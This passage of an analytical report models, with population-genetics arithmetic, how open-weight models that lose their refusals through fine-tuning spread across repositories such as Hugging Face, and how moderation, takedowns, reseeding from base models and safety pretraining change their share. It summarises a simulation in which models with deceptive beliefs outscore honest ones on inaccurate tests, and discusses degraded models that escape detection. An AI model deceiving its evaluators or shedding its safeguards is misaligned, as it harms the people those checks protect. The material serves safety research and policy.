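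If makers do move, figures from a single repository can be misleading. Suppose a third of all derivation, of intact and degraded models alike, moves from the repository that doubled its penalty to 0.2 to a site where the penalty is only 0.05. With u still at 2%, the degraded share eventually settles at 10% on the strict site and 40% on the lenient one. The strict site's degraded share has halved, but the share across both sites is still 20%.

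## Are degraded derivatives penalised at all?

Most degraded derivatives probably face little or no penalty. A model that loses its safety by accident usually looks like any other fine-tune, so moderators and users have no reason to treat it differently, and its penalty s is likely to be close to zero. When a maker removes safeguards on purpose and advertises this, moderators can find the model more easily, but so can people who want it, so its penalty could be positive or negative.

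Even at the low estimate of the degrading rate, 6%, keeping most new models intact would require a penalty of 0.12, so a penalty near zero would be too small. To reach 0.12 through takedowns alone, moderators would have to delete about one in eight degraded models before anyone built on them.

### Rules, labels and licences

According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary, the policy dated 10 April 2025 allows Hugging Face to remove content or disable access to it, and to suspend or close the uploader's account. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) mentions a milder measure, "unranking", which presumably makes a model harder to find without deleting it.

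Hugging Face's policy bans sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. It also restricts content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Before uploading content, users must take steps to minimize the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Read literally, that duty could cover many models that no longer refuse such requests, including those whose makers never noticed. But Hugging Face openly lists the thousands of deliberately modified models that WYSU reported.

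Enforcement seems to depend heavily on complaints. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face steps in only after users report a model. But the company's head of communications said in Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* that staff are always working to identify content that breaks the rules, including content that users report. She didn't answer a follow-up question about whether the company looks for such models proactively. Reporting a model opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

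Complaints work only if somebody notices the problem. A person who downloads a mathematics tutor is unlikely to ask it how to make a bomb, so a tutor that would answer can stay online indefinitely. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes in *Hugging Face* that a partner company scans models for malicious code. This automatic scan protects the person who downloads a file, but a model that refuses nothing can still pass it.

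Warning labels are more common than deletions, at least among the models that researchers can still see. Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, which hosted over 700,000 models, and 1,916 of them (16.52%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences". They treat the label as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged the model for breaking its rules. But contributors can add the label themselves, as ConductAtlas records, and its only effect is a warning that visitors have to click through. All 1,916 models were still online, so the figure isn't a takedown rate.

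The label might not put many people off, either. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says the label is meant to spare people violent and sexual content they didn't ask for. Someone looking for that content could use the label to find it.

Visibility probably matters more than warnings. 10a Labs found that one family of models without safeguards, Dolphin, powered 499 of the 1,643 applications in its survey. It attributes this mainly to Ollama, a program for running models locally, which offers Dolphin by default so that developers can add it with a single command. If so, a registry could penalise a model just by dropping it from the default list. Commercial hosts may already do something similar. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. This suggests that hosts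 are somewhat reluctant to offer uncensored models, although they may also leave out obscure fine-tunes of every kind.

Developers can forbid certain uses in a model's licence, but this doesn't seem to deter many people. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to 98 open models without safeguards, and the applications broke the licence terms of at least a quarter of those models.

Legal duties could raise s by making repositories delete more models. MLex reports that the European Commission was examining findings about tools on Hugging Face for making non-consensual sexual images, and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. Stricter enforcement against image tools wouldn't necessarily affect chat models. A duty on people who modify models might mainly deter them, lowering u instead of raising s.

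Finally, there is only weak evidence that users avoid degraded models because they work badly. The 20 deliberately modified models that Sokhansanj tested gave nonsensical replies 2.6% of the time and failed to reply properly in another 0.6% of cases, while five unmodified models did neither. A few users might notice a difference that small. Ordinary fine-tuning may leave nothing to notice. For example, Seth and colleagues built a clinical assistant whose medical score barely fell while its refusals dropped sharply.

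### What a takedown costs a model that people have already copied

Deleting a model prevents only the successors it hasn't left yet. If moderators eventually delete a fraction k of degraded models, and each deleted model would have left a fraction f of its successors after that point, the penalty is kf. For example, if moderators delete half of all degraded models, but each deleted model has already left 80% of its successors, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

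The 3,471 original models in 10a Labs' survey had 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 each. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, which is more than nine each, compared with about two for the remaining originals.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies. If all three stopped copying models without safeguards and nobody took their place, the average would drop from 2.4 copies to about 1.1. But others could easily take over, since at least 1,011 accounts already compress models and doing so requires no skill at removing safeguards.

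One of the three, Triangle104, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published, about 11% of all the copies in the survey. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face removed the account or the owner closed it. It says that copies of these models persist elsewhere, which is plausible, but gives no count.

Compressed copies may keep a model in use without giving it further descendants. In the IBM family that Laufer and colleagues traced, none of the thirteen compressed copies had children. Deleting an uncompressed original could therefore end a line of descent while thousands of people keep running the copies. The penalty s would then be high even though the harm continued.

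A takedown also has less effect when the model is available on other platforms. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the models they identified on Hugging Face were also available on at least one of five other sites. If a model did equally well on those sites, immediate deletion from Hugging Face would carry an average penalty of 0.67 instead of 1.

Evidence from image models suggests that deleted files don't always come back. After Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media reported re-uploads of at most about a tenth of the deleted models. If those were the only survivors and people built on them as much as before, the penalty would be about 0.9. The true number of survivors must be higher, since that figure leaves out private copies and any re-uploads that nobody recognized. Even so, a large repository that deletes a category of model can probably impose a substantial penalty. Hugging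 Face hasn't done this for chat models that have lost their refusals.

### Why download counts don't reveal the penalty

The models that Lin and colleagues identified had an average of 15,461 downloads each, but this doesn't show that degraded models do well. Ten models account for about 47% of the total, and most of the ten are developers' own releases. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million downloads, but it never had safeguards, so it isn't a degraded derivative. Without those ten, the average falls to about 8,100, which is still far above the typical figure, since only 8% of the models had more than 10,000 downloads.

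In Sokhansanj's data, the size of the penalty depends heavily on the comparison. The 8,608 modified repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, or about 5,500 for each one with a recorded count. A single intact chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. With that model as the standard, the penalty would be more than 0.999.

Using a different standard of comparison reverses the sign of s. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face, an average of about 2,600 each. The modified models would be more than twice as popular as that average, and s would be about −1.1.

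Neither number is a useful comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a major company's release, and few derivatives of any kind get nearly as many downloads. The average from Longpre and colleagues covers every type of model, from image generators to text classifiers. They also counted at most one download per user per day, whereas Sokhansanj's totals include repeat downloads, such as when somebody sets up the same model on a new machine.

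Raw counts also include automated downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests keep downloading an old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce this distortion, they count only downloads made within a year of a model's publication. They also leave out models with fewer than 200 downloads. That cutoff would be a poor choice for estimating s, because a heavily penalised model might never reach 200.

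Most importantly, s depends on how many successors a model has, and downloads don't measure that. Most people who download a model probably just run it. Copies are a little closer to successors, but they don't track popularity well. Compressed repositories made up 47.5% of Sokhansanj's collection but only 10.1% of its downloads. Some accounts also convert models almost indiscriminately. One of the three large copiers in 10a Labs' survey had converted more than 26,000 models, most of them with their safeguards untouched. We can't tell whether an average of 2.4 copies per degraded model reflects a penalty or an advantage without knowing how many copies a similar intact model gets.

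A useful comparison would pair intact fine-tunes with degraded ones that have the same parent, size, purpose and month of publication. The makers' reputations would also have to match, because a well-known maker's models attract more builders whether they are safe or not. Researchers would then count each model's derivatives over the next year. If the intact models had 1,000 derivatives and the degraded ones 900, s would be 0.1.

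To distinguish a penalty of 0.1 clearly from chance, the researchers would need about 700 successors in each group, even if successors arrived independently. Many fine-tunes have no successors, so the researchers might have to test thousands of models to find 700.

### When moderators miss some degraded models

Suppose moderators catch each degraded model with probability k and impose a penalty s on those they catch. The average degraded model then leaves

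(1 − k) + k(1 − s) = 1 − ks

successors, so the effective penalty is ks. If detection is random in every generation, ks simply replaces s in the earlier formula, and the degraded share of new models settles at u/(ks). Deleting a random half of degraded models therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 on all of them.

Deleting intact models by mistake reduces the penalty s further, because s is measured relative to intact models. If moderators delete half of the degraded models and a tenth of the intact ones, degraded models survive at 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times the rate of intact ones, so the penalty is 0.44 instead of 0.5.

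Degraded models are more likely to be penalised if detection is random, because a line that escapes once will probably be caught later. If the models inherit whatever lets them escape, the line is never penalised. Such inheritance is likely to be common. A fine-tune of a degraded mathematics tutor is usually another tutor that nobody tests for help with bomb-making, and derivatives of a model with an innocuous file name tend to have innocuous names too.

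The table compares the two cases when moderators delete 90% of newly degraded models. In the last column, the other 10% and all their derivatives are undetectable. Every model is intact at the start.

| Degrading rate (u) | Degraded share of survivors in the long run, random detection | Generations until most survivors are degraded, inherited escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 119 |
| 6% | 0.7% | 39 |
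| 60% | 17% | 3 |

If derivatives inherit their parent's ability to escape detection, undetectable models eventually take over at any degrading rate above zero, much as the subtly unsafe models did in the earlier moderation example. They still take over if further fine-tuning exposes them as often as it visibly damages intact models, but it takes longer. At a degrading rate of 2%, they become the majority after about 340 generations instead of 119.

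Moderators could use a model's ancestry to help identify whether it is uncensored. Lin and colleagues used uploaders' descriptions to map 17,104 models and the datasets used to train them. They trained a program to label a model partly by its neighbours on the map. For example, a fine-tune of an uncensored model on a toxic dataset is probably uncensored, even if its own description doesn't mention it. On models with known labels, the program found about 99% of the uncensored ones, compared with 74% for a keyword search.

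The method depends on uploaders naming the parent model and the training data, and an uploader who wants to hide can leave both blank. It was also trained on models that their makers described as uncensored, so its ability to find accidental damage is unproven. An error rate of about 1% becomes a problem when degraded models are rare. If one model in a hundred were degraded, roughly half of the flagged models would be intact.

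### A simulation in which stronger selection hardly mattered

Jonathan Eicher's *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* gives an example of how selection can fail when a test is inaccurate. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has an effect on the model's test score and a true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but has a negative true value. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation.

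The two settings that matter most are the strength of selection and the accuracy of the test. At a selection strength of 1, scoring 0.1 higher makes a model about 1.1 times as likely to leave a copy, and at 15 it makes the model about 4.5 times as likely. Accuracy is the correlation between a belief's effect on the score and its true value. Eicher ran the simulation 50 times at each setting.

Changing the strength of selection left the final share of deceptive beliefs between 0.190 and 0.214. Raising the accuracy from 0 to 1 reduced that share from 0.347 to zero.

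Haldane's theorem can't explain the first result, although the result resembles Haldane's in that the outcome barely depends on how strongly selection acts. In these runs, the children are exact copies of their parents, so there is no mutation for selection to balance. The simulation also measures a share, not the load that the theorem describes.

The first generation of models contains all the variation that selection can act on, and selection narrows it down to a few high scorers. Stronger selection does this faster, but the result is about the same. The test gives a deceptive belief the same score as a good one with the same signal, so putting more weight on the score doesn't help to separate them.

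Selection on a poor test can even make matters worse. Before any selection, the expected deceptive share is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is the accuracy. With a useless test (ρ = 0), this is 0.25, and selection raised it to 0.347. Models with high scores have more beliefs that raise the score, and if the test is useless, about half of those beliefs are harmful.

The formula also shows that the fall from 0.347 to zero in the second result exaggerates what a better test would achieve with a given set of models. Changing the accuracy changes the starting population as well as the test. At an accuracy of 1, a belief that raises the score can't be harmful, so the expected share is zero before selection begins.

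Later versions of the simulation added mutation and let the test change over time. Gradually improving the test's accuracy lowered the deceptive share by 0.044. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving accuracy, lowered the models' average true value by 0.060. Combining the two with mutation lowered the deceptive share by 0.087. The simulation models abstract beliefs, not measured refusals, but the logic resembles that of inherited escape, because a fixed test that misses something in a parent also misses it in the parent's copies, however harsh the penalty for failing.

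### If degraded models leave more successors

The penalty, s, is negative if people build on degraded models more often than on similar intact ones, which could happen with deliberately modified models. Some of the accounts that make compressed copies take requests, and the model that Venice.ai commissioned acquired 73 copies. Muah.AI, a service that runs on models without safeguards, reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. Makers also merge these models into new ones, and the most compliant model that Sokhansanj tested was a merge that included another uncensored model. None of this proves that s is negative, since intact models have customers and descendants too.

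To see what would follow, suppose a degraded model leaves 1 + b successors for every one that an intact model leaves, so that s = −b. Let R be the number of degraded models per intact model. If nobody restores degraded models, R in the next generation is

R′ = ((1 + b)R + u) / (1 − u).

Starting from a population with no degraded models, the ratio after t generations is

R = u/(u + b) × [((1 + b)/(1 − u))^t − 1].

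For any positive b and u, this grows without limit, so degraded models approach 100% of the population. The degrading rate affects only how long that takes. The table shows the first generation in which most new models are degraded.

| Degrading rate (u) | No penalty (s = 0) | 10% more successors (s = −0.1) | 50% more successors (s = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 17 | 8 |
| 6% | 12 | 9 | 5 |
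| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Better fine-tuning tools that cut u from 6% to 2% would delay a degraded majority by 23 generations if degraded models left as many successors as intact ones, but by only three if they left 50% more. Once degraded models exist and have an advantage, their share would keep growing even if u fell to zero. If one model in a thousand were degraded and degraded models left 10% more successors, they would be the majority after 73 generations without any further damage.

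The conjecture fails here because u does not affect the final share. As with any penalty below the error threshold, the load ends up equal to s, which is negative here.

Restoration would prevent degraded models from taking over completely. With b at 0.5, a restoration rate v of 0.2 and u at 6%, the degraded share settles at 51%, compared with 23% if degraded models had no advantage. Cutting u to 2% would lower the 51% only to 45%.

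## Do families of open models reach an equilibrium?

Families of open models probably don't reach the equilibrium that Haldane described. His result assumes a large population in which selection has had many generations to balance mutation, but most open models are only one or two derivations away from a base model. Over so few generations, penalties barely change the share of new models that are degraded, so it stays close to the degrading rate u. This supports the conjecture for new models, but it follows from how short the family trees are, not from Haldane's theorem.

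### How deep the family trees are

Laufer and colleagues reconstructed family trees of models from the parents that uploaders name. The trees contained 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Every chain of three ends in a fine-tune whose parent is also a fine-tune, so about 79% of fine-tunes were in the first generation, 16% in the second, and 6% in the third or later.

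A few lines of descent are much longer, at nearly 40 generations, and the IBM family mentioned earlier has 147 models over five generations. But many trees consist mostly of one model and its many direct children. The ten largest families also grew quickly at first and then levelled off, so a family may stop growing before it has many generations.

Popular models show the same pattern. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected 455 of the most downloaded language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. It found 383 derivation chains with one step, 118 with two and 13 with three.

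People also mostly use models near the top of the family trees. Longpre and colleagues had annotators trace the ancestry of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Only 7% of downloads went to models two or more derivations deep. A compressed copy of a fine-tune counts as two derivations, so the figure for models fine-tuned twice is probably lower.

The recorded family trees of models may be shallower than the real ones. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that naming a parent model is optional and that nobody verifies it. Someone who builds on another person's fine-tune may credit only the original base model.

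Ogawa and colleagues developed a way to check which model another was derived from. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit some of that rise. Using this, their program found the right parent for 74% of the models in small test trees, where guessing would succeed at most 17% of the time. The method requires knowing which tasks the models might have been trained on, so applying it to a whole repository would be difficult.

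Another error works in the opposite direction. Some trees start from a raw model that never refused anything, and the first chat model is one step down, so safety can be lost over fewer steps than the depth of the tree suggests.

### What a penalty can do in two generations

If a base model is intact and u is 20%, a fifth of its direct derivatives start out degraded, whatever the penalty s, because their parent isn't penalised. The penalty first affects new models in the second generation, by reducing how many have degraded parents.

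With s at 0.5, 100 first-generation models include 80 intact ones, which leave 80 successors, 16 of them degraded. The other 20 models are degraded and leave 10 successors, all degraded. Therefore, 26 of the 90 second-generation models, or 29%, are degraded. The table extends the calculation, assuming that nobody restores degraded models.

| Generation | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
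| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 35% | 29% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 46% | 34% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% | 38% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 82% | 40% | 20% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |

In the long run, the share of degraded models would be 100% without a penalty and 20% with the maximum penalty. But few models are enough generations deep to approach these limits. If 79% of fine-tunes are in the first generation, 16% in the second and the rest in the third, 24% of them are degraded without any penalty and 20% with the maximum penalty. Deleting every degraded model before anyone could build on it would therefore lower the share by only 4 percentage points. Halving u would lower it from 24% to 12%.

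This conclusion holds even if the recorded trees contain a fairly large error. If half of the apparent first generation actually belonged to the second, then without a penalty 30% of fine-tunes would be degraded, and the maximum penalty would reduce that only to 20%.

It doesn't apply to the models that survive moderation, because a penalty affects them immediately. If s is 0.5 and the penalty is deletion, 11% of first-generation survivors are degraded instead of 20%. It also doesn't apply to the few lines with dozens of generations, where the penalty has time to work.

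Weak penalties act especially slowly, because their effect builds up over the roughly 1/s generations that a degraded line lasts. With u at 2% and s at 0.1, the degraded share eventually reaches 20% but takes seven generations to get halfway. After two generations it is 3.8%, compared with 4.0% without a penalty.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, derive a similar limit for AI systems that compete to be copied. If the type that selection favours starts out rarer than a competitor, the average number of generations it needs to catch up is at least

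ln(initial ratio) / (difference in growth rates),

where the growth rates are logarithmic. In their simulations, the median time to get close to equilibrium ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. They warn that it is only an approximation to assume that a population is already at its equilibrium.

By the same arithmetic, a penalty would only slowly reduce the share of degraded models in a family where most are already degraded. If degraded models outnumber intact ones ten to one and no further damage occurs, intact models would need about 22 generations to become as common as degraded ones at a penalty of 0.1, and about 4 at a penalty of 0.5.

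### Going back to the base model

In Haldane's population, each generation has to come from the one before. People who make derivatives can also start from an old or new base model, so they have an intact parent no matter how many existing derivatives are degraded.

Suppose that a fraction m of each generation consists of new intact base models, and that degraded models face no penalty and are never restored. The remaining models are derivatives. A derivative is degraded if its parent was, or if the derivation damaged an intact parent, so the degraded share in the next generation is

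q′ = (1 − m)(q + u(1 − q)).

At equilibrium q′ equals q, which gives

q = u(1 − m) / (m + u − mu).

Without reseeding, m is zero and every model ends up degraded. With reseeding, the degraded share settles below 100% even though nothing penalises degraded models. That is the share of all models, including base models. Among derivatives alone, the share is u / (m + u − mu), which the next table shows.

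| Base models in each generation (m) | u = 6% | u = 20% | u = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 86% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 71% | 94% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 75% |
| 79% | 8% | 24% | 66% |

The value of m depends on how often people start from a base model, whether old or new. If each parent is counted once for every child, m is about 79% in Laufer and colleagues' data. Base models have far more children than most other models, so a simple count of models would give too low a value. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) found 750,495 models with recorded family ties on Hugging Face in February 2026, and 61,386 of them (8%) were base models.

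With u at 20%, an m of 79% gives an equilibrium degraded share of 24%, the same as the calculation from tree depth. The share's distance from equilibrium is multiplied by (1 − m)(1 − u), or about 0.17, each generation, so it nearly reaches equilibrium in two or three generations. Families of open models may therefore be close to a steady state after all, but one in which fresh starts balance new damage and selection plays little part.

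This steady state depends on how often people start from a base model rather than a fine-tune. If fine-tunes became so good that only one derivation in ten started from a base model, the share would rise to 71%. The formula also counts every new base model as intact, so q would fall even if a developer released one that refuses less than the degraded derivatives of its predecessor.

### Changes that mostly go one way

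Licence changes on Hugging Face tend to go in one direction, unlike Haldane's random mutations. A child model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, and Laufer and colleagues were able to order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went the same way. If the changes had been random, no ordering could have put much more than half of them in the same direction.

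Licence changes mostly went from restrictive or commercial terms to more permissive ones. For example, the licence for Google's Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses, but Gemma's derivatives most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which has this rule. Changes in the task a model performs were even more consistent, with 95% following one order. On average, a parent model's description is also about twice as long as its child's.

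These traits show how strongly common habits and tools can push a whole repository in one direction, even without selection. If 15% of derivations change a trait and nobody changes it back, almost half of all lines will have changed after four generations, even if the change doesn't make a model more popular. But the traits are labels and text that uploaders supply, so they don't show whether refusals change in the same way.

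Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. Changes therefore seem to be concentrated, with most of the children in some families sharing the same ones. Suppose that each child of one parent has a 15% chance of changing a trait, always to the same new value. A child then matches its parent 85% of the time, while two siblings match only 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Siblings match more often than parent and child only if more than half of the children share the same change.

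If damage to safety is concentrated in this way, an average u can be misleading. An average of 20% could mean that every family has a degrading rate of 20%, or that one family in five is degraded in every derivation and the others never are. With no penalty, 36% of the second generation would be degraded in the former case but only 20% in the latter, because further fine-tuning would add no damage to the safe families. A penalty inside a fully degraded family would also achieve nothing, since the family has no intact derivatives to take over.

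Deliberate change can also be much faster than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt after its environment changes. Selection can only spread a behaviour that some members already have, so it may take arbitrarily long if those members are rare. A population adapts faster if its members learn and pass on what they learned, provided the learning is effective enough, and faster still if they also generate and test several variants of themselves.

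Fine-tuned models pass on what they learned, so a popular dataset or tool could degrade or restore most of a family in a single generation. Lo and Zhao show that searching harder with the wrong test only leads to the wrong behaviour sooner. A developer who tries many fine-tuning recipes and keeps the model that is best at mathematics may choose one that no longer refuses harmful requests.

### Chance and a few popular parents

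Chance has a large effect on families of open models, because a small minority of models have most of the derivatives, according to *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*.

Suppose that u is 20%, there is no penalty, and one first-generation fine-tune becomes the parent of half of the second generation. On average, 28% of the second generation will be degraded if that fine-tune is intact, and 68% if it is degraded. The expected share is still 36%, but any single family is unlikely to be close to it.

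Biologists call random changes like this genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies the theory of drift to models that learn from earlier models' output. In the simplest version, a model's knowledge is a collection of common and rare items, and a child model learns from n random samples of its parent's output. Rare items tend to disappear by chance. The probability that two randomly chosen items differ, a standard measure of variety, falls on average to 1 − 1/n of its previous value each generation.

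Adding real data to each generation prevents a complete collapse, much as immigration preserves variety in a small, isolated population. If k real samples arrive per generation and make up a small part of the training data, the variety settles at a fraction

2k / (2k + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample keeps two thirds of the variety and ten keep 95%, however large the rest of the training set is. The number of real samples matters, not their share.

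Gilestro's rule doesn't show that a handful of new base models per generation could keep a repository safe. The rule is about drift, which weakens as the number of samples grows, so a fixed number of immigrants remains sufficient, but damage from fine-tuning doesn't weaken as a repository grows. If u is 20% and ten intact base models join each generation of 100, the formula for reseeding gives a degraded share of 71% among derivatives. If ten join each generation of 10,000, and they are no more popular than other models, the share is over 99%.

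Gilestro doesn't claim to cover this case. The simulation reproduces the permanent losses of Muller's ratchet, but not the harmful mutations that drive it. Its immigrants are also samples of real data, not new models.

One of Gilestro's experiments is more directly relevant to repeated fine-tuning. Three lineages of a small language model each learned a new skill in every generation for six generations. Each round of training mixed 150 examples of older skills with 300 examples of the new one. In lineages that were not required to merge with others, accuracy on the first skill rose slightly, from 85% to 88%. The experiment didn't test refusals, but if they can be maintained in the same way, including some safety examples in every fine-tune might keep damage from accumulating.

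### Merging

Merges are still too rare to affect the overall share much. They made up about 2% of the models with family ties in February 2026 and about 1.3% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample for 2025.

Averaging the weights of two models dilutes whatever only one of them has learned. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the idea that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin used that idea against Darwin, arguing that any rare improvement would be diluted away before selection could spread it. Dilution might be useful when it reduces damage. Merging a degraded fine-tune with its intact base model could restore some of the fine-tune's lost refusals, which would add to the restoration rate v.

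Gilestro's six-generation experiment gives this idea limited support. Lineages that had to merge with another lineage in every generation fell from 65% to 27% accuracy across the six skills. Those that merged with their own ancestor from three generations earlier reached 66%. Merging with an ancestor was therefore much safer than merging with another lineage, but lineages that never merged did best, at 80%.

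Other tests in the same work suggest why merging an intact model with a degraded one could go wrong. Long separate training did little harm to a merge if the two models had learned different things, but merges failed when the models had learned conflicting answers to the same questions. An intact model and a degraded one conflict in this way, because one refuses requests that the other answers. The merged model might not fall halfway between them, so anyone who merges models would need to test the result.

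### When the equations of population genetics apply

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) sets out conditions under which the standard equations describe families of language models. A model must not change after its release, and its success must depend on how well it performs, not on how common similar models are. People must choose parent models in proportion to that success. Each new model must inherit its parent's behaviour, except for changes that occur with fixed probabilities, and each generation must depend only on the one before it.

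Open-weight models easily meet the first condition, because a published file does not change. The other conditions are more doubtful, because s can change when moderators are overstretched and u can change when a new tool becomes popular.

Dalla Riva doesn't regard every departure from the theory's conditions as serious. Deliberate engineering may bring a population to the same result sooner. But the theory fails if engineering changes what people are aiming for, or if the environment changes too quickly. Deliberately removing safeguards seems to be a change of aim, at least where the original developer wanted the model to refuse. Dalla Riva considers the conditions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market.

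These problems affect calculations over two or three generations less than those of a long-run balance, because the shorter calculations need u and s to stay roughly constant for only a few derivations. At a penalty of 0.1, u and s would have to stay roughly constant for dozens of derivations to reach Haldane's equilibrium, and new base models would probably replace the whole family first.

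## Which lowers the share more, fewer degrading derivations or heavier penalties?

At equilibrium, halving the degrading rate u lowers the degraded share as much as doubling the penalty s. But most open models are only one or two derivations from a base model, and among new models this close to the base, lowering u reduces the share far more than raising s. Raising s has more effect when the share is measured among models that remain available after moderation.

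### Three changes to the same repository

Suppose that 20% of derivations from intact parents cause damage (u = 0.2), degraded models leave 40% fewer successors (s = 0.4), and nobody repairs them (restoration rate v = 0). In the long run, half of new models are then degraded. The table shows the degraded share if better tools halve u to 0.1, moderators double s to 0.8, or repairs raise v to 0.1. The column for today's family trees uses the mix of generations in Laufer and colleagues' data. The last column assumes that the penalty is deletion.

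| Change | New models, long run | New models, today's family trees | New models, first generation | First-generation models still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 23% | 20% | 13% |
| Halve u | 25% | 11% | 10% | 6.3% |
| Double s | 25% | 21% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Raise v to 0.1 | 40% | 22% | 20% | 13% |

In the long run, prevention and penalties lower the share equally, and repair lowers it less. Repair would match them only if v reached 0.5. In the first generation, penalties and repairs come too late to affect new models, and a penalty changes only how long those models stay available.

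Several things can change this ranking, including the starting penalty, s. Doubling s lowers the share more in the last column only because s was already fairly high. With u at 0.2, doubling s beats halving u when s starts above about 0.36. If s starts at 0.1, halving u would cut the degraded share of available models from 18% to 9%, while doubling s would cut it only to 17%.

When some derivations restore safety, halving the rate of degrading derivations (u) lowers the long-run share more than doubling the penalty (s) does. Without restoration, the two changes have the same effect. With a restoration rate (v) of 0.1, halving u lowers the share from 40% to 21%, while doubling s lowers it to 24%. A penalty above 0.5 can't be doubled, because s can't exceed 1.

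Prevention and penalties also tend to affect different models. Suppose that half of the damage is accidental and half deliberate, and that each kind of degraded model has descendants of the same kind. If safer tools halve only the accidental damage, the long-run share of unsafe derivatives falls from 50% to 38%. If moderators instead recognise only deliberate damage and double the penalty on it, the share falls to 40%. Doing both lowers it to 26%.

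### Base models whose safety lasts

The developer of a base model can lower u for all its derivatives at once. Developers usually add safety training at the end, when the model has already learned almost everything else. Safety pretraining instead puts safety into the main body of training data. SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained this way. Its developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages to give them a safe context, and turned the worst pages into educational articles and dialogues in which the model refuses.

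SafeLM keeps its refusals well after fine-tuning, but it does worse on general tasks than a similar model with ordinary training. Pretraining every new model like SafeLM would also be very expensive. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses SafeLM to teach other models. The student model writes its own answers to safety prompts, and training moves its prediction for each token towards SafeLM's.

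Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised compliance with harmful requests by 5.00 percentage points in a student the same size as SafeLM and by 11.58 points in a model with conventional safety training. By the 10-point rule, the student would count as intact and the conventional model as degraded, although one pair of averages can't establish a rate. The student scored 48.20% on general tests, compared with 27.42% for its teacher. The method also improved Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a developer could train one small teacher and reuse it for larger models.

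Developers can also remove documents on a dangerous subject from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that might help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two suspicious keywords, and in one version a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining documents.

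The filtered models still performed poorly on the subject after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. The effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the effects of safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The strictest filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, many of them harmless.

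Filtering mainly lowers h, the harm that a degraded model does, and may leave u unchanged. A filtered model can still lose its refusals. It will then comply with a request for help with a weapon but provide little useful information, so a test of compliance would count it as degraded. The public benefits anyway, because the harm per new model is hq, so halving h reduces it as much as halving q does. But the benefit is limited to the filtered subject, and it doesn't extend to information in a document that someone gives the model.

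Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data can give lasting protection, but filtering out simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, doesn't. They cite the research behind SafeLM as one of the disappointing cases. Shang and colleagues' better results therefore need repeating, preferably with broad instruction data, which usually weakens refusals far more than mathematics data does.

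It is also unclear how well filtering works in the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as the models got larger. But Casper and colleagues mention a case in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI.

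### Safer fine-tuning tools

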